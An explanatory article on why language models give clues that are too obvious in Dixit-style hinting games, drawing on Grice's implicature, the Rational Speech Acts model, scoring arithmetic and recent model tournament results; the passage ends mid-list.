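# Why language models give obvious clues when a subtle one is called for

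## What makes a clue literal, obvious or subtle?

A subtle clue is one that only some listeners understand. People give such clues when they mention a surprise party in front of the person it is for, or write a satire that has to get past a censor. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have mostly done this badly in experiments so far. When the task is to reach only part of an audience, they tend to say so much that everyone understands. Researchers have seen this in guessing games, where a model hints at a picture, a secret word or a point on a scale, and in stories that a model writes with a hidden meaning. It is less clear why this happens. Models may reason poorly about their listeners, choose a poor strategy, or prefer plain statements because of their training.

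In *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026), language models played a picture game called Visual Allusions. A storyteller gives a clue to a card, and guessers try to find that card among several on the table. The storyteller is told to give a clue that only some of the guessers will get. In one round, GPT-5 had a picture of a many-headed dragon and gave the clue "Too many heads of department". Every guesser found the card, so GPT-5 scored nothing as storyteller.

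The clue is a pun. The dragon doesn't run a department, and nothing in the phrase literally describes the picture, although Ahuja and colleagues describe the failure as being too literal.

### Wording, outcome and judgement

Whether a clue is literal depends on its wording, but whether it is obvious depends on how listeners interpret it. A literal clue describes what is there, such as the objects in a picture, without figure of speech or allusion; "a dragon with many heads" would have been one. An obvious clue conveys its intended meaning to every listener, a just-right clue to only some, and an obscure clue to none. The listeners' votes are needed to tell which of these a clue was, because its wording is not enough.

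In *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models*, Kommers, Mihai and colleagues (2026) showed human and language-model raters a clue alongside all the cards on the table. The raters judged whether the clue fitted only one picture, left real doubt about a plausible target, or pointed to no picture in particular. A clue counts as "overspecified" if raters judged that it fitted only one picture, regardless of how guessers responded to it.

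These words are often used interchangeably in the literature. The abstract of *Beneath the Surface* gives a percentage of "literal" clues for the best model, and the results table gives the same figure for "obvious" ones, meaning clues that every guesser solved. The study did not score how literal the wording was. The rules of Dixit, the board game that Visual Allusions borrows from, also mix the two ideas. In Asmodee's *Dixit Rulebook* (2022), the example of a clue that is too easy is one that is "too descriptive". That is sound advice for a beginner, since describing the card is the quickest way to give it away, but it doesn't work as a definition, because the dragon clue describes nothing and still gives the card away.

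A clue can be both literal and figurative. Kommers and colleagues discuss the clue "David and Goliath", given for a card with two figures of different sizes. It alludes to the Bible and also describes the picture. The researchers first asked raters to label each clue as either literal or figurative, but so many clues were both that they switched to separate scales for literalness and figurativeness. The dragon clue is also both, because it makes a joke about management and includes a head count.

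| Clue | Given by | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Too many heads of department" | GPT-5 | Pun | Obvious: every guesser found the card |
| "Root privileges, above the weather" | GPT-5 | Pun on a computing term | Obvious |
| "The price of paradise" | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Figurative | Just-right: some found it |
| "Sometimes, the greatest journeys happen while standing still" | Gemma 3 27B | Aphorism | Obscure: nobody found it |
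| "A woman in a long blue cloak" | GLM-4.6V-Flash | Literal | Raters judged it overspecified |
| "Let it go" | A human player | Allusion to a song | Three of four guessers found it; raters saw room for doubt |

All the models in the table are older or much smaller than the strongest models of December 2026.

A clue's difficulty also depends on who is listening. Kunda and Rabkina (2020), in *Creative Captioning*, proposed Dixit as a long-term challenge for AI and wrote sample captions for its cards. One card shows a rabbit in front of three doors. "A difficult choice among three options" names nothing in the picture, yet most people could match it to the card with a little thought. Another caption for the same card, "Monty Hall", is immediately clear to people who know the probability puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, but meaningless to others.

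### Grice's cooperative speaker

Listeners routinely understand things that a speaker's words do not state. The standard account of how they do this comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he imagines two people talking about a friend who has started work at a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. With the last remark, the speaker strictly says only that the friend has stayed out of prison, but may be conveying that he is the type to steal from his employer. Grice uses the term *implicature* for what a speaker conveys beyond what the words say.

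"Subtext" is a looser and more literary word for meaning that a text conveys without stating it. A single remark can have a subtext, and so can a whole book. In *Animal Farm*, for example, George Orwell attacks the Soviet Union under Stalin without mentioning either.

Grice's explanation starts from an assumption that people make about each other. They expect a speaker to contribute whatever the purpose of the conversation requires at that point, which he calls the Cooperative Principle. He spells it out in maxims under four headings:

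- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

Implicatures often arise when a speaker breaks a maxim so openly that the listener has to look for a reason. Grice's best-known case is a tutor's reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy. The letter praises only the student's English and regular attendance. The reader reasons that the tutor knows the student and knows that the job calls for more than this. The reader therefore concludes that the tutor thinks the student is no good at philosophy but would rather not write it down.

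The guesser solves the dragon clue in similar steps. Taken literally, a complaint about departmental heads fits no card on the table. The guesser assumes that it must fit one, tries the other sense of "heads", and sees a picture with far too many. The pun adds a step to the reasoning, but every guesser can take it.

Grice's account does not treat a hint that everyone understands as a fault. An implicature counts, on his account, only if the speaker thinks the hearer can work it out. The hearer must also have the necessary background knowledge, and both parties must know or assume this. His maxims of Manner rule out needless obscurity. Grice wrote the maxims as if the purpose of talk were "a maximally effective exchange of information", though he admitted that this was too narrow. Given that purpose, speakers may be as indirect as they like as long as their addressees understand them, but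 they fail if an addressee misses the point. For example, people say "You shouldn't have" when they receive a present, and everyone understands this as thanks even though the words are literally a reprimand.

### When only some should understand

Grice did notice the other kind of case, in which two adults are talking in front of a child. One is deliberately obscure, "though not too obscure", so that the other adult will understand and the child will not. If the other adult notices the obscurity, the speaker also conveys that they shouldn't pass the message on to the child. The Cooperative Principle still holds because the speaker wants the other adult to understand, and the child is only overhearing.

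Hinting is harder when the speaker cannot tell which kind of listener he has. *The Logic of Indirect Speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) discusses a driver who hints at a bribe to a police officer. A corrupt officer will recognise the offer, while an honest one will not have enough evidence to prove bribery beyond a reasonable doubt, even if he understands the hint perfectly well. The lack of proof protects the driver, but in the games the wrong listeners have to miss the meaning altogether.

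### A round of Dixit

Dixit, a 2008 game by Jean-Louis Roubira, penalizes players for giving clues that are too clear. Each player holds six cards with dreamlike illustrations. The storyteller chooses one of their cards, keeps it hidden, and says a word or phrase that it suggests. Every other player secretly passes the storyteller the card from their own hand that best fits the clue. The storyteller shuffles these decoys with the real card and lays them all face up. The other players, called guessers, then vote in secret for the card they think is the storyteller's, and they may not vote for their own.

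If some but not all guessers find the storyteller's card, the storyteller and each guesser who found it score 3 points. If everyone or no one finds it, the storyteller scores 0 and every other player scores 2. Guessers also earn a point for each vote their decoy attracts. With *n* players and *v* votes for the storyteller's card, Kunda and Rabkina write the storyteller's score as 3 when 0 < *v* < *n* − 1, and 0 otherwise.

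Asmodee describes an example round with six players. Pink is the storyteller, and her card reminds her of life passing from one generation to the next, so she says "Rebirth".

| Player | Voted for | Votes received | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink (storyteller) | – | 2 | 3 |
| Blue | Pink's card | 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Green | Pink's card | 0 | 3 |
| Violet | Blue's card | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow | Blue's card | 0 | 0 |
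| Red | Violet's card | 0 | 0 |

Two of the five guessers found the card, so the clue was just right. If Violet, Yellow and Red had found it too, Pink would have scored nothing and the other five players 2 points each. Pink would also have scored nothing if the clue had been so private that nobody followed it, and the others would have collected decoy points in addition to their 2 points each.

This scoring rule is also used in the research to measure clues, but a bad clue can score well by luck. If the clue is gibberish and the three guessers in a four-player game vote at random among three cards, each has a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly. All three miss 8 times in 27, and all three are right once in 27. In the other 18 cases, or two-thirds of rounds, the storyteller gets 3 points for a meaningless clue. Real guessers do not vote at random, and a good decoy can draw all their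 votes, so the true rate for a bad clue is probably lower. Still, a just-right result in a single round is weak evidence of skill. An obvious result is much better evidence that the clue gave the card away, because random voting would rarely produce it.

In their pilot studies, Kommers and colleagues found that when a clue was completely ambiguous, at least one judge would often pick the right card by chance, which made the clue count as a success. They turned to raters because of this problem.

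### The general rule

Ahuja and colleagues define the task broadly enough to cover more than card games. A speaker wants to convey a private meaning to an intended audience, *A*, which includes at least one but not all of the listeners. The speaker says or writes something, and each listener interprets it using what they know. Let *S* be the set of listeners who arrive at the speaker's meaning. The speaker succeeds if and only if *S* = *A*.

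The equation fails if anyone in the audience misses the meaning or anyone outside the audience catches it. Grice's maxims are a guide to avoiding the first failure, but they offer little help with the second.

Dixit is a lenient version of the rule because it doesn't matter which guessers understand the clue, as long as some do and some don't. With three guessers, there are eight possible sets *S*, and the storyteller scores with six of them, all except nobody and everybody. A speaker who must reach one particular partner and no one else succeeds with only one of the eight. Some of the later experiments use this stricter task, with a teammate who should understand and an opponent who should not.

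In either version the speaker has to predict how other people will take a phrase. The ability to represent what others know, believe and intend is called theory of mind, and researchers often treat games like these as a test of it. The speaker also needs some difference between the listeners to exploit, usually a difference in common ground, which is knowledge that two parties share and know they share. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes common ground that comes from belonging to the same community, such as doctors' knowledge of medical terms, from common ground that comes from experiences people have had together. The clue "Let it go" relies on the first kind. The player who gave it had a card with a cloaked woman in the snow and was counting on some of the others to think of the song from Disney's *Frozen*.

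Knowledge that only two people share can divide an audience more sharply. *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982) gives an example in which Anne mentions to Pierre the man he met yesterday. Pierre may have met a dozen people that day, but he knows that Anne is aware of only his meeting with Jacques, so she must mean Jacques. A stranger who overhears her on the bus will understand every word, because her phrase is entirely literal and contains no pun, metaphor or allusion, but will have no idea whom she is talking about.

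## What must a speaker work out to give a subtle clue?

Anne knew about a meeting that the stranger on the bus had never heard of, so the stranger missed what her remark meant. A Dixit storyteller rarely has such an advantage. She can see her own six cards, but she has to guess what the other players know, what they will associate with a phrase, and which decoys they will put next to her card.

Kunda and Rabkina describe her problem as a search. She goes through every card in her hand and every phrase she could say about it, estimates the probability that some but not all of the others will vote for that card, and takes the combination with the highest probability. The same procedure works for any speaker who wants to reach only part of an audience:

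1. Think of candidate clues.
2. Estimate how each listener will read each candidate.
3. Score the likely outcomes against the aim.
4. Give the clue with the best score.

Nobody could carry this out in full. Kunda and Rabkina suggest limiting clues to about four words, but a vocabulary of 20,000 words still allows 160 quadrillion four-word strings. People presumably think of a few phrases and check those. They can also choose a card to fit a clue, and Kommers and colleagues point out that human storytellers often play a card because they already have a clue in mind. The models in their experiments had to find a clue for a card they had not chosen, which is probably harder.

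Estimating the votes takes the most knowledge. The storyteller has to consider what the card shows, what the phrase could mean and what story might connect the two. She also has to allow for the decoys, because each of the other players will choose the card from their own hand that best fits her phrase. If she says "winter" for a card with snow on it and nobody else holds a wintry card, everyone will probably find hers. If several players hold one, perhaps nobody will. The result of a detailed description depends much less on the other players' cards, so it is the easiest to predict, but the predicted score is zero.

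### The Rational Speech Acts model

In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned Grice's cooperative speaker into a calculation, now known as the Rational Speech Acts model, or RSA. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out in three layers:

- Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × ⟦u⟧(s)
- Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])
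- Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

Here *s* is what the speaker has in mind, such as a particular object, and *u* is what she says. P(s) is how likely the listener thought *s* was before she spoke. ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the words are literally true of *s* and 0 otherwise. C(u) is the penalty for saying *u*, based for instance on its length, and α is how strictly the speaker sticks to her best option. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

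The literal listener knows only what words mean. The speaker imagines how this listener would interpret each clue she could give, and prefers the one that would make him most confident of the right answer. The pragmatic listener considers which clue such a speaker would give for each possible answer, and uses this to infer the answer from the clue he hears.

Scontras and colleagues give an example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". They set α to 1 and ignore costs, so the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the literal listener's chance of picking the right object after hearing it.

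Suppose she means the blue circle. The literal listener is certain to pick it if he hears "circle", but has only a 0.5 chance if he hears "blue", which fits two objects. She therefore says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third of the time. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally good, so she says each half the time. When the pragmatic listener hears "blue", he compares one-half for the square with one-third for the circle. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.6 and 0.4. He leans towards the square because, if she had meant the circle, she would probably have said "circle". Grice's reader draws the same kind of inference from the tutor's silence about philosophy.

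Goodman and Frank reviewed the evidence for the model in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016). In an early test, participants saw sets of simple shapes and divided $100 in bets between the possible answers, and the model's predictions correlated strongly with the average bets. Most later studies tested listeners rather than speakers, so there is less evidence for the speaker's half of the model. People also don't seem to take the reasoning very far. In several experiments, participants did no better than chance when a puzzle needed extra layers of "I think that you think", although about 15% showed signs of deeper reasoning in a more complex task.

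The speaker in this model wants to be understood, so her best clue is an obvious one. For the blue circle she should say "circle", because every listener will then pick the right object. A Dixit storyteller with the same three objects would have to say "blue", and her success would depend on what the guessers believed about her. The illustrative figures below are for three guessers who decide independently and pick each object with the probability they assign to it being the right one.

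| What the guessers assume | Chance that each picks the blue circle after "blue" | Chance that the clue is just right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; they take the word literally | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A cooperative speaker (α = 1) | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| A strictly cooperative speaker (α = 4) | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| A speaker who avoids giveaways | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Guessers of the last kind reason that a speaker with the blue circle has to say "blue", because "circle" would give it away, whereas a speaker with the blue square could just as well say "square". So when they hear "blue", they lean towards the circle, while a listener who expected plain cooperation would lean towards the square. A listener model that covers only vocabulary and general knowledge will miss this difference, so the storyteller also needs some idea of what the guessers think she is trying to do.

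### A partner and an eavesdropper

In the stricter version of the task, the speaker must give a clue that one listener understands and another doesn't. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) extended RSA to this case using the word game Decrypto. Alice and Bob share four numbered secret keywords. Each turn, Alice receives a three-digit code and gives a hint to the keyword behind each digit. The hints should let Bob work out the code without letting Eve, an eavesdropper, do the same. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but she sees all the hints and codes from earlier turns.

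Alice's utility for giving hints *u* when the code is *m* is:

U(u, m) = β × log Lit(m | u) + ε × log(1 − Eve(m | u))

Lit(m | u) is the probability that a literal listener who knows the keywords recovers the code, and Eve(m | u) is the probability that Eve does. The weights β and ε, each between 0 and 1, represent how harmful a misunderstanding and an interception, respectively, would be on that turn. Alice chooses each hint with probability proportional to exp(λ × U), where λ plays the same role as α in the basic model.

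If both weights are 1, adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities. Alice is then looking for the hint with the highest chance that her partner gets it and Eve misses it, provided that the two guess independently. Here is an illustration with invented probabilities, for a single hint to the keyword "thunder":

| Hint | Partner gets it | Eve gets it | Only the partner gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
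| "Lightning" | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| "Zeus" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| "AC/DC" (the band recorded "Thunderstruck") | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| "Stolen" (as in stealing someone's thunder) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

"AC/DC" is the best hint, although it is riskier for the partner than "lightning" or "Zeus". The best hint can change with the state of the game. Eve needs two interceptions to win, so if she has none going into the eighth and last turn, one interception does no harm. Lupu and colleagues set ε to 0 in that case, and the obvious hint, "lightning", becomes the best choice.

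Bob can do better than a literal listener by remembering that Alice is hiding something. Lupu and colleagues show that he should favour meanings that Alice would expect Eve to miss. In one of their examples the keywords include "star" and "jazz", and Alice's first hint is "fusion", which fits both because stars run on nuclear fusion and jazz fusion is a style of music. Suppose Eve has seen earlier hints for "jazz" that were about music, and would therefore get "fusion" with probability 0.6 if it meant jazz and 0.2 if it meant star. Her chance of missing it is then 0.4 for jazz and 0.8 for star, so with all the weights at 1, Bob should guess star two times in three. To do this he has to estimate what Alice believes about Eve, and he will go wrong if Alice hasn't thought about Eve at all.

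Lupu and colleagues also argue that even if Alice chooses perfectly, she will run into avoidable interceptions if she has the wrong idea of Eve. Suppose she believes that Eve has only a 10% chance of guessing correctly from any hint in the table. She will then choose "lightning", expecting Eve to fail nine times in ten, but Eve will guess correctly nine times in ten. If Alice always takes the top-scoring hint, though, an error matters only when it changes which hint comes top. She could underestimate all of Eve's chances in the table by half and would still pick "AC/DC". Lupu and colleagues' conclusion that Alice does best only if her estimate of Eve is exactly right is therefore too strong.

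A speaker doesn't have to make these estimates explicitly. In *Know your audience*, Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) used trial and error to train a small captioning model, the speaker, to describe an image to two listener models. Each listener tried to pick that image out of a set of four, scoring 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The speaker's reward was the first listener's score minus the second's. When the second listener saw only shades of grey, the speaker went from captions like "the yellow jacket with a black hood" to just "yellow". When the second listener saw only the top right-hand corner of each image, the speaker learned to mention objects elsewhere in the image.

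With everyday photographs, the speaker again switched to colour words, such as "red and white" for a cyclist. Both listeners did far worse than at the start, because colour alone does little to identify a photograph, but the second listener's performance fell further, so the reward still went up. The speaker had also practised with the same two listeners throughout, whereas a Dixit player may have just met the other players.

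### The arithmetic of a Dixit clue

Dixit's scoring rule can be used to work out what a clue is worth. All the numbers below are made up to show how the rule works.

Take three guessers who vote independently and each find the card with probability *p*. All three find it with probability p³, and all three miss it with probability (1 − p)³. The chance of a just-right clue is what remains:

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³

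This chance simplifies to 3p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of only 0.75 when *p* is 0.5. A just-right clue earns 3 points, so the storyteller's average score is three times that chance.

| Clue | Each guesser's chance of finding the card | Just right | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 0.95 each | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Fairly easy hint | 0.9 each | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Looser hint | 0.6 each | 0.72 | 2.16 |
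| Even chance | 0.5 each | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Reference that one guesser knows | 0.95, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.93 | 2.79 |

A storyteller who misjudges the guessers can score far less than she expects. Suppose she thinks that *p* is 0.6 for her clue when it is really 0.9. She expects 2.16 points per round but averages 0.81, because all three guessers find her card in 73% of rounds. Her strategy was sound, and she may have passed over a plainer clue on purpose, but anyone who looked only at the votes would conclude that she habitually gave her card away.

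The reference does best because the storyteller can rely on a difference between the guessers. Its average difficulty doesn't explain the result, since the mean of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.2 is 0.45, and a clue that gave every guesser a 0.45 chance would earn only 2.23. With a clue that is equally hard for everyone, she has to hope that some happen to guess right and others wrong.

A just-right clue is also less likely if the guessers think alike. Suppose that half the time all three interpret a clue the same way, so they are right or wrong together. Even when *p* is 0.5, the chance of a just-right clue then falls from 0.75 to 0.375. If they always think alike, the chance is zero, and the storyteller cannot score even if she judges the difficulty perfectly.

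The chance of a just-right clue also rises with the number of guessers, since each extra person might miss it. When *p* is 0.9, the chance is 0.27 with three guessers, 0.34 with four and 0.41 with five. Ahuja and colleagues used four-player games, which have three guessers, while the human games that Kommers and colleagues drew on had four guessers. The same clue could look better in the larger games for this reason alone.

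Gibberish succeeds two times in three if the guessers vote at random, but less often if they converge on a decoy. Suppose one decoy happens to suit the gibberish, and the two guessers who can vote for it each do so 90% of the time and choose the storyteller's card 5% of the time. The decoy's owner cannot vote for it and picks at random from the other three cards. The storyteller then succeeds about 40% of the time, usually because the decoy's owner picks the storyteller's card.

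The other players also score, and a storyteller who wants to win should take that into account. Kunda and Rabkina propose an alternative strategy for this, making the expected number of votes for her card as low as possible while keeping it above zero. Taken literally, that would reward a clue that almost nobody understands, since an expected 0.1 votes is above zero. A more sensible measure is the storyteller's lead over the average opponent. In a four-player game, she gains 1.33 points on that average when one guesser finds her card and 0.67 when two do. She loses 2 points when everyone finds it and 3 when nobody does. With independent guessers, the best *p* is still about one-half.

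### Where the calculation can fail

GPT-5's dragon clue, "Too many heads of department", could have come from a mistake at any of the four steps.

The model may have had too few candidates to choose from. If each guesser would find every clue it considers at least nine times in ten, then even a model that estimates those chances perfectly and picks the best clue will average at most 0.81 points. RSA is little help here, because the researcher normally supplies the list of things the speaker could say, such as the four words for the coloured shapes. Goodman and Frank list the origin of these alternatives as an open question. A Stanford course handout includes "reasoning about all possible utterances" among the model's limitations. The speaker's formula requires a sum over every message she might have sent, and ordinary language allows an unlimited number of them.

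GPT-5 may instead have had the wrong listener model and predicted that at least one guesser would miss the pun. Humans misjudge their listeners too. Goodman and Frank cite a large body of evidence that human speakers are egocentric and prone to error. In the experience of Lupu and colleagues, misunderstandings in Decrypto often arise because the players know different things. For example, "fusion" doesn't hint at "star" to someone who has never heard of nuclear fusion. But speakers can overestimate their listeners as well as underestimate them, so a wrong listener model explains why clues are too obvious much more often than too obscure only if the speaker consistently underestimates the listeners.

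A speaker may have the wrong aim. If she follows the basic RSA formula, she will look for the clue that makes her listener most certain, and she will lose at Dixit however well she understands the other players. Goodman and Frank note that helpful speakers often say more than they need to, such as "glasses and no hat" where "glasses" would do. This can be a reasonable precaution when the listener might not draw the inference, but it loses points in Dixit.

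A subtler version of this mistake is to aim to leave the guessers in doubt. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) presents a version of RSA in which the speaker cares about what her listeners will do, and about their beliefs only as a means to that. In Dixit, the listeners act by voting, and Kunda and Rabkina assume that each guesser votes for the card that seems most likely. Suppose all three guessers give the storyteller's card a 40% chance and two other cards 30% each. Raters who judged the clue by how much doubt it left would approve of it, because none of the guessers is sure, but all three vote for her card and she scores nothing.

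Finally, a speaker may make a correct estimate and then ignore it. Lupu and colleagues test for this by having Alice predict Eve's guess after she has given her hints. If she predicts that Eve will work out the code, she should have chosen different hints. But such a prediction has other possible explanations. A model that predicts an interception on nearly every turn may be failing to account for Eve not knowing the keywords, which is a fault in its listener model. Alice may also be able to predict Eve's guess when asked, but not have tried to before choosing her hints.

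## How often do models give their card away?

To measure how often models give obvious clues, Ahuja and colleagues ran a Visual Allusions tournament of 100 games, each with four players drawn from a pool of seven models. Averaged over the seven models, 69% of clues were obvious.

The pool consisted of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B from Google. Gemma is a fairly small model that anyone can download. All seven were more than a year old by December 2026.

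### The tournament

The researchers made their own deck of 156 pictures with Google's image generator, Imagen 4. For each picture they chose four things at random from lists of animals, plants, mythological creatures, household objects, vehicles and places, and asked for a "dreamy, surreal painting" that combined them. A game ended when a player reached 30 points. The line-ups varied so that every pair of models met about equally often.

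Every player's instructions included the scoring rules. The storyteller's prompt called for a sentence, story or poem that fitted the card without being "so obvious that everyone guesses it" or too obscure for anyone to solve. Players had no memory of earlier rounds, so a storyteller couldn't find out during the game that its clues were too easy.

Six of the models used a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Gemma did not, but its prompt, like the others, included an instruction to think step by step first.

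| Model | Obvious | Just-right | Obscure | Storytelling points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 40% | 8% | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 38% | 3% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 26% | 2% | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 24% | 4% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 23% | 3% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 24% | 1% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76% | 23% | 2% | 2.4 |

Each model played in about 57 games and averaged 3.7 turns per game as storyteller, so each row is based on roughly 210 clues. The percentages for obvious clues therefore have a margin of error of six or seven points. Gemma's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance, but the gap between those two and the rest is probably real. The other five are too close to rank.

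A storyteller who succeeded on every turn would have scored about 11 points per game. The models scored between 2.4 and 4.3. Each score is the number of just-right clues multiplied by 3, so the scores aren't separate evidence.

The overall game scores ranged only from 24.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 27.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the points had nothing to do with skill at giving clues. When a storyteller fails, every other player gets 2 points. About three-fifths of every model's score came from other players' failed clues, based on subtracting the points for storytelling, guessing and decoys from each total. GPT-5 earned the most points for guessing but had one of the lowest storytelling scores.

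The paper's abstract calls Gemini 2.5 Pro the "best performing" model because it had the highest game score, but Gemma gave fewer obvious clues. In this tournament, only the two Gemini models clearly fit the paper's suggestion that the biggest reasoning models tend to do better than their smaller relatives. GPT-5 was level with GPT-5-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Is the clue to blame?

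Ahuja and colleagues argue that storytellers failed almost entirely because of their clues, not because they misread the pictures or couldn't follow instructions. Their evidence is that few clues were obscure, whereas a model that misread its card would hint at something that wasn't in the picture and send guessers to other cards. The guessers evidently saw well enough too, because the points players earned for their decoys imply that decoys drew only about 15% of votes and the storyteller's card drew about 85%.

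An independent tournament supports the earlier point about models' ability to understand pictures. In *DIXITWORLD*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 504 rounds of a similar four-player game with six older or smaller models. They also quizzed the models separately on matching a ready-made caption to one of six pictures. GPT-4o did best on the quiz, with 76% correct, but only 19% of its clues as storyteller were just right. Gemma 3 27B scored 63% on the quiz and was the best storyteller, with 32% of its clues just right.

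Mo and colleagues also compared three sizes of one model, Qwen2.5-VL:

| Parameters | Correct on the quiz | Just-right clues |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 37% | 14% |
| 32 billion | 63% | 15% |
| 72 billion | 62% | 5% |

The 32-billion-parameter version was much better than the smallest at connecting words with pictures, but only slightly better at choosing words that only some players would connect with a picture. The drop at 72 billion may not mean much, since each of the six models in the main tournament had only 84 turns as storyteller, and 5% of 84 is about four clues.

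A failure to follow instructions is harder to rule out. The prompt told storytellers not to give a clue that everyone would guess, but they usually gave one. A model might have tried to be subtle and misjudged the guessers, or it might have stopped following the instruction and written an attractive caption. The votes would look the same in both cases, so it would help to have each storyteller predict them in advance.

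The prompt was at least clear about the aim. The prompt in earlier Dixit games, reported in *Can They Dixit?* (Balepur, Nguyen and Ki, 2025), explained the scoring but then asked the storyteller for a sentence or phrase that "describes this image". Models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced literal captions such as "Child reaching for the moon", which are hard to fault when the prompt asked for a description.

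The deck may also have contributed. Each picture combines four random things, so two cards will often have little in common. When Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the clue "When nature learns to sail, even butterflies can guide us across still waters", everyone found its card. To mislead anyone, another player would have needed a card with butterflies, a boat or something similar, and may well not have had one. Dixit's own cards are open to many readings, so players using them might have had better decoys for the same clue. A good storyteller would allow for weak decoys by giving a vaguer clue, and it could get some idea of how varied the deck was from the six cards in its hand. All the games used this one deck, so it isn't clear how far the 69% depends on it.

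The results of Mo and colleagues suggest that such details matter. They used 84 Dixit-style illustrations, and their prompt asked storytellers for "metaphorical and emotional language". More than 78% of clues failed, but this figure includes obscure clues as well as obvious ones, so it isn't necessarily worse than the results of Ahuja and colleagues. Guessers identified the right card only 48% of the time on average, so at least a third of all clues must have been obscure, and no more than about two-fifths can have been obvious. Mo and colleagues report that their larger models tended to be too specific, while the smaller ones were often too literal or too vague. Giving the card away is therefore the typical mistake of the stronger models in the Visual Allusions tournament, but not of every model in every version of the game.

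### Why did Gemma do best?

Surprisingly, Gemma 3 27B, the only model without a reasoning mode, gave the fewest obvious clues. This doesn't seem to be a fluke of one deck. Gemma was also the best storyteller in Mo and colleagues' study, though it beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by only one clue out of 84. Their human raters judged its clues to have the best balance between vague and obvious. When Kommers and colleagues gave six open models only the rules, Gemma's clues were overspecified least often.

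The tournament results aren't enough to conclude that reasoning makes clues worse, for instance by letting a model find more ways to make its clue fit the card. Gemma lacks a reasoning mode, but it also differs from the other models in size and training, and no model played both with and without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did reason, produced almost as many just-right clues as Gemma.

Gemma may simply write more vaguely. Its obscure clue about journeys that "happen while standing still" would suit many dreamlike pictures. Gemma had the highest share of obscure clues and the lowest share of obvious ones, as you would expect from a habitually vague storyteller. Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same success rate with fewer than half as many obscure clues, so it may have judged its audience a little better.

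A vague storyteller can also benefit from lucky guesses, although Balepur and colleagues expect decoys to keep these rare in a real game. They included a player who chose captions from a list of 30, cards and votes all at random. It averaged 8.9 points per game, while the five models averaged between 18.8 and 29.3. That gap is reassuring about the game as a whole, but random votes and decoys would have lost this player many points whatever its captions were like. The published scores don't separate the roles, so how often a random caption succeeds is still unknown.

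### Does it help to remember earlier rounds?

A person who gave away their card in one round would probably give a harder clue in the next. Ahuja and colleagues tested whether models do this in a separate set of games. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each played against two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 20 games without memory and 20 in which players remembered the last three rounds. Three rounds are enough to see each of the three players as storyteller once. The researchers kept the memory short because very long inputs can make models perform worse.

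| Model | Obvious, without memory | Obvious, with memory | Just-right, without memory | Just-right, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 90% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 81% | 7% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 76% | 7% | 19% |

Memory helped Gemini and Claude, which each went from fewer than one just-right clue every two games to about one per game. Judging from the scores, each model was storyteller about six times per game and gave about 120 clues in each condition. With that many clues, Claude's improvement is unlikely to be chance, and Gemini's is probably real too. GPT-5 also saw the results of its earlier clues, but its new ones were hardly any harder.

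The improvement suggests that Gemini and Claude could give harder clues than they did by default, and that they gave easy ones partly because they lacked information about how easy the guessers found their clues. But even with memory, about four in five of their clues were obvious.

So few clues succeeded that one or two more could decide a game. Gemini won 20% of its games without memory and 75% with it. GPT-5's share of wins fell from 53% to 25% even though its clues barely changed, so wins alone are weak evidence of clue quality.

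The rates in this table are not comparable with those from the tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of obvious clues was 59% there and 91% here without memory, although the model, the deck and the type of prompt were the same. Several things about the three-player game make an obvious result more likely:

- Only two guessers have to find the card, so there is one fewer who might miss it.
- Both guessers are copies of the same model and will tend to read a clue the same way.
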